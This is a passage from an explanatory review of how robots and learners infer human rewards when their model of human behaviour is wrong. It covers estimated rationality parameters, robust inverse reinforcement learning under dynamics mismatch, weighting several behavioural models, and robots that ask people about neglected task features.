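They constructed an example in which the model that predicts behaviour worse is better at inferring what people want. In everyday terms, three drivers want a quiet journey and six want a fast one. Two of the quiet drivers take a lane and one takes the main road. Two of the fast drivers take the main road and four take the motorway. Model A predicts exactly these proportions. Model B wrongly predicts that two thirds of fast drivers take the main road and one third take the motorway. Both models identify the drivers in the lane and on the motorway with certainty, so they differ only on the three on the main road. Each of these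 three has a 50 percent chance of being a fast driver under model A and a 67 percent chance under model B. Two of them are fast drivers, so model B gives a higher joint probability to what the three want (0.148 against 0.125).

Model B does better because its error happens to cancel an error in the observer's prior, which treats quiet and fast drivers as equally common when two thirds of drivers want speed. With the correct prior, model A would do just as well. A better behavioural model can therefore make inference worse when another part of the calculation, such as the prior, is wrong.

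### Learning less from what the model cannot explain

An observer who knows that the model is imperfect can watch for signs that it is failing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by inferring β together with the reward:

P(R, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, β) × P(R, β)

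If some reward function explains the behaviour well, a high β becomes probable and the robot learns from what it has seen. If none does, a low β becomes more probable. At β = 0 every reward function predicts the behaviour equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the reward don't change. Horter and colleagues lower β when a choice looks like a known bias, but estimating β from how well the reward functions fit requires no list of biases. The rewards need a fixed overall scale, because halving β while doubling every reward gives the same predictions.

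When a person pushes a robot arm to correct its movement, the robot has too little time for the full calculation. It instead compares the push u with u\*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

estimated β = k / (2λ [ |u|² − |u\*|² ])

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much they mind the effort. Pushing a cup straight down lowers it efficiently, so β is high, but β is low for a mostly sideways push that lowers the cup slightly, because the person was probably trying to change something else.

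In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people corrected the way it carried a cup. In some tasks they corrected a feature in the robot's model, such as the cup's height above the table. In others they corrected the cup's tilt, which the model left out. When the model lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced the robot's regret compared with a fixed β. When the model included it, there was no significant difference. Estimating β stopped the robot from drawing false conclusions about height from corrections to tilt, but it did not teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

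The method fails when a wrong reward function explains the behaviour well. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a goal that the robot's model did not include. Some of the movements also happened to avoid a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Richer sets of reward functions make such coincidences more likely, and then only more varied behaviour can expose them.

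A systematic bias can go undetected in the same way. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain the short-sighted person's choices perfectly by inferring that the person values the far item at 1.7 instead of 10, so those choices would not lower β. Bobu and colleagues note that even when β does fall, the robot can't determine whether its set of reward functions is too small or its model of human choice is wrong.

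### When actions have different effects

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for protecting against a more specific error, where the demonstrator's actions have different effects from the learner's. Suppose an autonomous car learns from someone who always steers for home but whose car skids into a ditch one time in ten, while the autonomous car never skids. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the learner reach each place as often as the demonstrator did, so the learner will drive into the ditch on purpose one time in ten.

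The robust method trains the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. If this probability is one in ten, the opponent's moves cause all the visits to the ditch, and the learner's own policy is always to drive home. Under ordinary IRL, if being home is worth 1 per step, being in the ditch is worth −1, and γ is 0.9, the learner loses 1.8 out of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues proved that in an example with this structure, the right α removes the loss completely.

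They also bounded the loss from ordinary IRL in general:

loss ≤ γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the size of the largest reward. The distance d is the total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, at the state and action where that difference is largest. If one car skids five percentage points more often than the other, d is 0.1, because one outcome's probability is 0.05 higher and another's is 0.05 lower. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is then 9, and total reward can range from −10 to 10.

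This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a tiny error in the transition probabilities can badly distort the inferred reward. Viano and colleagues' learner uses the reward only in the environment where it was fitted. The bound limits how much the resulting policy loses in that environment, but does not guarantee that the reward would be right anywhere else.

In grid simulations, the robust method clearly outperformed ordinary IRL when the demonstrator's environment was much noisier than the learner's. When the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse because its policy was too cautious. The designer must also choose the opponent's strength. If the opponent is too weak, performance falls as the mismatch grows, as in ordinary IRL, and an opponent that is too strong also reduces performance somewhat. Viano and colleagues suggest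 setting the strength from a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics. The method doesn't protect against short-sightedness or inattention, and if the demonstrator wanted to take a detour, the method may wrongly attribute it to the opponent.

### Several models at once

Instead of relying on one behavioural model, an observer can keep several and let the data change their weights:

P(R, f | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | f(R)) × P(R) × P(f)

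P(f) is the initial weight of behavioural model f. Suppose the observer of the near and far items starts with equal weight on discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. After five near choices, the weight on 0.5 has risen to 97 percent, and the observer thinks it 61 percent likely that the far item is worth only 4. The observer still favours the wrong value, but the observer who considered only 0.9 was more than 99.9999 percent sure of that value.

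This works because the far item has only two possible values, and neither explains the choices well with a discount factor of 0.9. If the item could have any value, a discount factor of 0.9 and a value of 1.7 would explain the choices just as well as a discount factor of 0.5 and a value of 10. The data could never separate the two, so the observer's conclusion would depend on the initial weights.

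Some biases always create this problem. In the slot-machine task of Biechy and colleagues, a biased and an unbiased person can make every choice with the same probability, so an observer who starts out 30 percent sure that the person is biased will still be 30 percent sure after a million choices. It is not known whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. Forcing a long run of losses on the person can reveal it when it is strong, but this would rarely be acceptable outside a laboratory.

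Weighting also can't help if every model on the list is wrong in the same way. Milli and Dragan's mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour may have failed for this reason, since participants departed from both models in ways nobody had identified.

### Asking about the gaps

Asking questions is a gentler way to intervene. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person guiding a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes keeps its distance. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to pay attention to it.

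The model represents this by giving each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(path) )

φ_i measures feature i along the path, such as closeness to the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care and a person who wasn't paying attention look the same. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model filters out features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then names the remaining ones and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than they did with no guidance or after simply watching the robot.

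This approach detects inattention but not consistent mistakes. If someone always passes too close to the laptop because they misjudge the distance, the feature will vary little, so the robot will not ask about it.

New demonstrations also demand more work from a person who has already found the task difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, replaces these demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it has learned about features that the person demonstrated carefully, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of paths and asks which is better, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of that uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions focus on them.

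In simulations, the paths that scored highest under the inferred reward were on average 13.0 percent better after five questions, and 11.3 percent better after ten, than with the standard way of choosing questions. The largest advantage in any one setting was 30.8 percent, after four questions. Twelve people then answered ten questions per task, for two tasks, under each of four conditions. Discarding the unreliable beliefs significantly improved the inferred rewards. Telling people which feature to focus on did too, and it also made the questions easier to answer. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

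This is some of the best evidence that a protection of this kind works with real people, but the researchers made the problem easier by setting the participants' goals and giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. In practice, the robot would have to work out that list and could get it wrong. In the simulations, the robot sometimes classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then discarded good evidence and did worse until the answers had replaced that evidence.

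The robot also needs a behavioural model to interpret people's answers. After telling people to focus on one feature, it assumes that they ignore all the others when they compare two paths. In the simulations, where the simulated people did this, the robot quickly learned about the neglected feature but did not learn how to balance it against the others. When only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Real people may not follow the instruction so strictly. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all.
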